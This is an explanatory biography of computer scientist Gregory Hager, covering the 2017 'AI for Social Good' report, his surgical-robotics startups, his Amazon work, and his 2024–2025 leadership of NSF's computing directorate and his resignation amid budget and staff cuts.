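Three months earlier, on 7 June 2016, the CCC had held a public workshop in Washington on uses of AI that benefit society. The White House science office and the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence were co-sponsors. More than 300 people attended, 75 of them from industry, and another 3,500 watched online. Hager was one of the organisers and the first of eleven authors of the report, which Hager, Drobnis and colleagues (2017), in *Artificial Intelligence for Social Good*, dated March 2017. (Some citations give 2019, when it went into an online archive.)

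By "social good" they meant work that improves life for a broad population, even if it brings no direct economic return. The report covers four areas, with examples of systems already in use or on trial:

- **Urban computing.** In Pittsburgh, a system called Surtrac adjusted traffic lights to the vehicles approaching them. In its first deployment it cut travel times by 25 percent and waiting times by more than 40 percent.
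- **Sustainability.** A project called PAWS learned from past poaching where poachers were likely to strike, then planned patrols for game wardens that poachers would find hard to exploit.
- **Health.** Software searched routine hospital records for early signs of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. One study had found that each hour's delay in treatment raises deaths by 7 to 8 percent.
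- **Public welfare.** Chicago had about 200,000 buildings from before the ban on lead paint, far more than it could inspect. A model predicted which children were at risk, so that inspectors could visit before a child was poisoned.

These are concrete benefits, but some of the people who built the systems also helped write the report. Stephen Smith led the work on Surtrac, Milind Tambe and Fei Fang worked on PAWS, Suchi Saria on sepsis and Rayid Ghani on lead poisoning. The examples show what their designers thought AI could do, and an independent evaluation might have been less favourable.

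Hager and his colleagues wanted AI researchers to measure what their methods changed in the real world, a tougher standard than the field usually required. Researchers could publish a paper by showing that a method was more efficient or worked in simulation. Measuring real-world change takes longer than the six-month cycle of AI conferences, so the group called for new journals and prizes to help young scientists build careers on such work. They also wanted researchers to start from a real problem, work in teams with experts on it, and build models whose reasoning people can inspect. They warned that an opaque model might reach its conclusions through racist or sexist inferences without anyone noticing.

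Some of their other proposals would be controversial now. To offer help early, they suggested combining public data with "the growing body of surveillance data" to find people in danger of becoming homeless or going to prison, and using social media and school records to find pupils who were falling behind. But police could use the same list of names as easily as social workers could, and the people on it might never know. They recognised the privacy and bias problems but treated them largely as research challenges to solve along the way, and gave less attention to whether a city should assemble such a database at all.

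They also wrote that concerns about the ethics, safety and legal position of future AI were a legitimate subject for research and policy, but should not crowd out the benefits that AI could deliver soon. In May 2017, Hager and Tom Kalil, a former White House technology official, contributed to a CCC blog post on the economic and social benefits of AI. The post introduced a longer article, which Computing Community Consortium's *Posts Tagged ‘AI’* credits to Kalil. In June, Hager contributed to another post, on proposals for Congress to speed up innovation with data. It described the availability of data as a major factor in the direction of AI research.

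### People and machines together

Hager has argued most consistently that machines should extend what people can do. In 2018 he took part in a session called "Artificial Intelligence: Augmenting Not Replacing People" at the annual meeting of the American Association for the Advancement of Science, according to the Computing Community Consortium (CCC). He made the same case to Luther College, and it fits his work on surgical training. In January 2022 he discussed medical robots on the CCC's podcast, in an episode that also covered data privacy and the sense of touch, according to Douglas.

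The 2016 AI100 panel expected this kind of partnership in hospitals because jobs often combine tasks that are easy for a machine with tasks that are hard for it. A robot may be able to carry supplies to the right room but need a person to put them away. Similarly, driving a needle through tissue is fairly simple once someone has placed it correctly. By this reasoning, the partnership would last only until machines can do the hard tasks too.

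Hager and colleagues gave a different reason in the social good report, based on respect for people's autonomy. They wrote that a person who has better control, insight or knowledge than the machine must be in charge and should not take orders from it. The rule is sensible for most of the systems they discussed, which advised nurses, inspectors and game wardens. It does not settle who should be in charge when the machine is better at the task, as may happen in surgery if robots like the one that operated on pig gallbladders in 2025 keep improving.

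## What did he do in industry and at the National Science Foundation, and why did he leave?

Hager's belief that machines should extend what people can do also shaped the two companies he co-founded. One makes equipment that helps doctors guide a needle, and the other tried to make factory robots easy to set up. He later worked for Amazon and then ran CISE, NSF's computing directorate. He left after eleven months, as the Trump administration cut NSF's staff and grants.

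### Startups

An ultrasound image shows only a thin slice of the body, so a doctor guiding a needle towards a tumour can easily lose sight of the tip. In 2009 Emad Boctor and Philipp Stolka of Johns Hopkins fixed two small cameras to an ultrasound probe. Together the two views give the needle's position in three dimensions, and software draws its path and target on the live image. Hager, Boctor, Stolka and Dorothee Heisenberg founded Clear Guide Medical to develop the device, according to Johns Hopkins Medicine's *Ultrasound Device Invented at Johns Hopkins Now in Clinical Use*. R&D World dates the company to 2010 and says the device was cheap and portable enough for a family doctor's office.

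In 2014, the company won permission to sell its first product, Clear Guide ONE, which Johns Hopkins Hospital and the clinical centre of the National Institutes of Health used. Another product, Scenergy, lays a detailed CT scan over the live ultrasound picture. AuntMinnie's *Clear Guide lands FDA nod for ultrasound/CT fusion unit* reported that the FDA cleared it through the 510(k) route. That route requires a company to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale, which does not establish that patients do better. Innolitics' *Clear Guide SCENERGY* lists an FDA decision of 8 December 2017 that also covers MRI scans.

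Clear Guide Medical seems to have stayed small. AuntMinnie's *Clear Guide raises $3M in funding* describes a round in which investors had committed only $1.5 million, with another $1.5 million possible later. The company describes itself as privately held and based in Baltimore, and invites investment to expand its sales abroad.

Ready Robotics raised far more money but failed. Each maker of factory robots has its own programming language and controls, so workers have to learn each brand separately. At Johns Hopkins, Hager, Kelleher Guerin and Sebastian Riedel developed five patented inventions to make robots easier to use, according to Standard Bots' *The Patented Technology Behind ForgeOS* (2026). One detects a newly connected camera or gripper and creates the controls for it, which someone normally does by hand. Another lets people train a robot in virtual reality. Ready Robotics licensed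 the patents in 2016 and used them in ForgeOS, an operating system meant to work with any major brand of robot arm.

READY Robotics raised at least $41.5 million but closed in August 2024, two months after Hager joined NSF. Crowe (2024) reported in *READY Robotics, maker of ForgeOS, shuts down* that a funding round had collapsed at the last minute. ForgeOS had to compete with the controllers and software that manufacturers supply with their robots, so using it meant paying for a second system and an extra computer to run it. The manufacturers had made their own software easier to use, and many programmers already knew it. Industrial robot sales also fell 30 percent in 2023.

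Chetan Kapoor made a broader criticism in a comment on Crowe's article. He wrote that university researchers tend to think programming is what holds robots back, but that much of the work is fitting a robot into a production line, tuning it and getting it to recover from errors. If he is right, Ready solved only part of its customers' problem.

In November 2024 Standard Bots, a New York robot maker, bought Ready's software, patents and trademarks but hired none of its former staff, according to Demaitre (2024), in *Standard Bots acquires READY Robotics' IP to advance AI for robot training*. Standard Bots was still selling ForgeOS in 2026. In February 2025 a customer commented under Crowe's article that a year-old Ready system had stopped working because its licence had expired, and that nobody knew how to fix it.

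NSF credits Hager with 39 patents and with helping to found four startups. The other two are probably Theater.io, which analyses videos of surgery, and Ikona Medical, which developed software for reviewing images from a camera that patients swallow. Hager was a technical adviser to both, so it is more accurate to call him a co-founder of two companies and an adviser to two. The biography *Gregory D. Hager* lists him as a co-founder of Ready Robotics, but Crowe names only Guerin and Benjamin Gibbs.

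### Amazon

In September 2022 Hager became director of applied science for two of Amazon's shopping technologies. Just Walk Out uses cameras and other sensors to charge customers for the goods they take, so they can leave without stopping at a till. The Dash Cart is a shopping trolley that identifies items as the customer puts them in. He then led technical development at Amazon Robotics, which builds machines for the company's warehouses, and stayed until May 2024. A 2026 IEEE conference biography says he led technology development groups in both areas, but doesn't specify which parts of the products they built.

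The shopping job was close to his research. To bill customers correctly, a system has to recognise from video when they pick up an item or put it back, much as his surgical programs recognised a surgeon's gestures. A shop is in some ways harder to analyse than a surgical training bench, because many people move around at once and block the cameras' view of each other.

### Running CISE

In CISE's March 2024 newsletter, Dilma Da Silva, then the directorate's acting head, welcomed Hager as her successor, and he started on 3 June. He was in charge of a budget of nearly a billion dollars. According to NSF's budget request for 2025, the job also made him a co-chair of NITRD, the federal computing research program he had helped review in 2015.

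CISE supports "nearly 80 percent of fundamental computing research at U.S. universities", according to CRA's *Cuts to NSF and CISE Directorate Jeopardize American Leadership in Computing*. CRA's *NSF Budget Cuts Would Put the Future of U.S. Innovation and Security at Risk* uses nearly the same phrase for NSF as a whole. Most of NSF's computing grants come from CISE, so both statements probably come from the same estimate. A university group that loses CISE's support therefore has few other places to apply.

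When NSF announced his appointment, Hager mostly promised to continue CISE's work. His newsletters show his interests more clearly. In the summer 2024 issue, he invited proposals for reducing computing's environmental damage and asked for ideas that went beyond saving energy. That autumn he promoted test beds, where researchers can try out an AI system under realistic conditions before the public has to rely on it, for example to see how well it makes transport decisions.

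In March 2025 two pioneers of reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards, won the Turing Award, computing's highest honour. Hager pointed out at the time that their ideas, like deep learning and cryptography, had taken decades to mature. He argued that a funding agency therefore has to support both work with an obvious use and work with "no specific result in sight". He had made a similar argument to Congress in 2015. For CISE's fortieth anniversary in 2026, he asked researchers to send in stories of how ideas in computing had become useful.

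The best-known AI project of his term was the pilot of the National Artificial Intelligence Research Resource (NAIRR), which gives researchers and teachers access to computing power, data and AI models. NSF and other agencies launched the pilot on 24 January 2024, according to NSF's *Democratizing the future of AI R&D* (2024), more than four months before Hager arrived. By the time of his first newsletter, *A Message from CISE Leadership*, teachers could apply for resources to use in their classes, and anyone who applied by the 15th of a month would get an answer by the end of that month. One early user studied thawing Arctic permafrost with overhead images.

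NSF says the pilot had supported more than 600 research teams and 6,000 students by spring 2026, and gives much of the credit to Katie Antypas, who heads its office for research computing. Hager ran CISE for less than half of the pilot's run up to then. NSF has since gone further with a new centre to widen access to AI computing, as Kelley (2026) reported in *The National Science Foundation is building out the government's AI research infrastructure*.

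### The events of 2025

In January 2025 NSF began checking its grants against President Trump's executive orders. In February it dismissed 170 employees, including some AI specialists, according to *Trump cuts come to the National Science Foundation* (Nover, 2025). The CRA said this was 10 percent of the workforce and that CISE had suffered significant cuts. It expected the cuts to save almost nothing, since less than 9 percent of NSF's spending went on overheads. After a court ruling on 3 March, NSF agreed to take back 84 of the 170.

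On 18 April NSF announced that it was ending more than 400 grants (Zhang, 2025, *NSF Director Resigns Amid Mass Grant Cuts, Looming Layoffs*). The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), Trump's cost-cutting office, called them "wasteful DEI grants", meaning grants for diversity, equity and inclusion. NSF said it would no longer fund activities aimed at a particular race, sex or other legally protected group. It also stopped funding misinformation research that, in its view, could help restrict Americans' free speech.

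The new policy was hard to reconcile with the law, which lists bringing more women and under-represented groups into science among the benefits that NSF considers when it judges proposals. NSF responded that it could still pursue this goal through activities open to everyone.

According to a list that researchers compiled themselves, CISE's Computer and Network Systems division was among the parts of NSF that had lost the most grants. Some of CISE's recent work was also the kind the administration objected to. In his first newsletter, Hager had announced awards for diversity and inclusion in AI research and reported that CISE's advisory committee was re-examining its plan to bring a wider range of people into computing.

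An executive order soon led the government to abolish several groups of outside experts, including the ones that advised CISE. Hager had once served on the CISE committee.

NSF's director, Sethuraman Panchanathan, resigned on 24 April, 16 months before the end of his term. Earlier that month the White House had told him it would ask Congress for only $4 billion for NSF in 2026, according to Diverse's *NSF Director Resigns Amid White House Budget Cuts and Staff Reduction Directives* (2025). That was a cut of about 55 percent. DOGE had also asked him for a plan to lay off half the staff.

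The White House said its request would cut climate and clean energy research, "woke" social science and other low-priority fields. The request would keep funding for AI and quantum information science at current levels, as Michigan Public (2025) reported.

Hager left on 9 May. On the same day, NSF announced that it would cut its senior executive posts from 143 to 59, according to AIP's *The Week of May 12, 2025* (2025). Scientists on loan to NSF, mostly from universities, would no longer supervise federal employees. This rule might well have applied to Hager, who had come from a university and was returning to it, but he had already announced that he was leaving.

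### Why he left

Hager wrote to computing researchers three times in about three weeks. In the April newsletter, which NSF sent around the time of Panchanathan's resignation, he reassured them that AI and quantum technologies "remain key priorities" and that much of CISE's work fitted the plans of the new White House science chief. He acknowledged that the advisory committees no longer existed, but said that CISE still wanted to hear from researchers, in conversation at conferences or through workshop reports.

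Hager's official *Farewell Message* (2025) gives no reason for his departure. In it, he thanked his colleagues, mentioned the "added challenges and uncertainty" that researchers faced, and named Ellen Zegura, head of the Computer and Network Systems division, as acting head of CISE.

He gave his reasons in a letter that the CRA published within days of his departure. He cited the cuts to NSF's budget and the limits on what it could do, and wrote that his ability to carry out his vision, speak for computing research and provide "authentic leadership" had "diminished to the point that I can have more impact outside NSF".

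In the letter he also quoted Alondra Nelson, a sociologist who had just resigned from NSF's governing board. Nelson had argued in *Time* that people who stay on advisory boards without real influence lend legitimacy to a process that no longer deserves it. Hager quoted a milder remark of hers, that leaving "allows me to speak more clearly in my own language".

The reassuring newsletter and the letter don't necessarily conflict, because Hager could welcome the money for AI and still think the overall plan would damage his field. He was right that AI and quantum research were safe, at least in the White House's request. But protecting them while halving NSF's budget would have meant even deeper cuts elsewhere, probably including other kinds of computing research. Two months earlier, he had reminded researchers that today's AI grew out of work with no obvious use at the time.

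He wrote the first two messages as a government official, on NSF's own mailing list, which probably explains why he did not criticise the administration in them. The letter is the best evidence of his motives, although it is his own account and he wrote it after the decision. The events of that spring support it, since in three months he had lost staff, grants, his outside advisers and the director who appointed him.

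### CISE and Hager since May 2025

Congress rejected most of the proposed cut and approved $8.1 billion for NSF's research directorates in 2026. *NSF Slashes Research Programs to Support New Tech Initiative, Insiders Say* reports that NSF was holding back $1 billion or more of it, and describes a memo cutting the budget of one mathematics and physical sciences unit by 30 percent. Quinn (2026) reported in *NSF May Finally Get a Director. Will Anything Change?* that NSF still had no permanent director in mid-November 2026.

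Irina Dolinskaya now leads CISE. She became its deputy head in mid-2025, according to NSF, and took sole charge in 2026 when Zegura moved to an agency-wide AI post. In a reorganisation announced in December 2025, CISE replaced its divisions with broader sections, and its staff gained more freedom to decide how many expert reviews a proposal needs. NSF (2026) said fewer layers of management would make it faster and more efficient.

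Hager returned to Johns Hopkins as a professor of computer science. His keynote biography for the IEEE conference also lists him as director of the university's Laboratory for Computational Sensing and Robotics. An undated Hamlyn Symposium biography gives that title to Russell Taylor. Hager has probably succeeded Taylor, but neither biography dates the change. In his resignation letter, Hager promised to keep advocating for computing research from outside the government.
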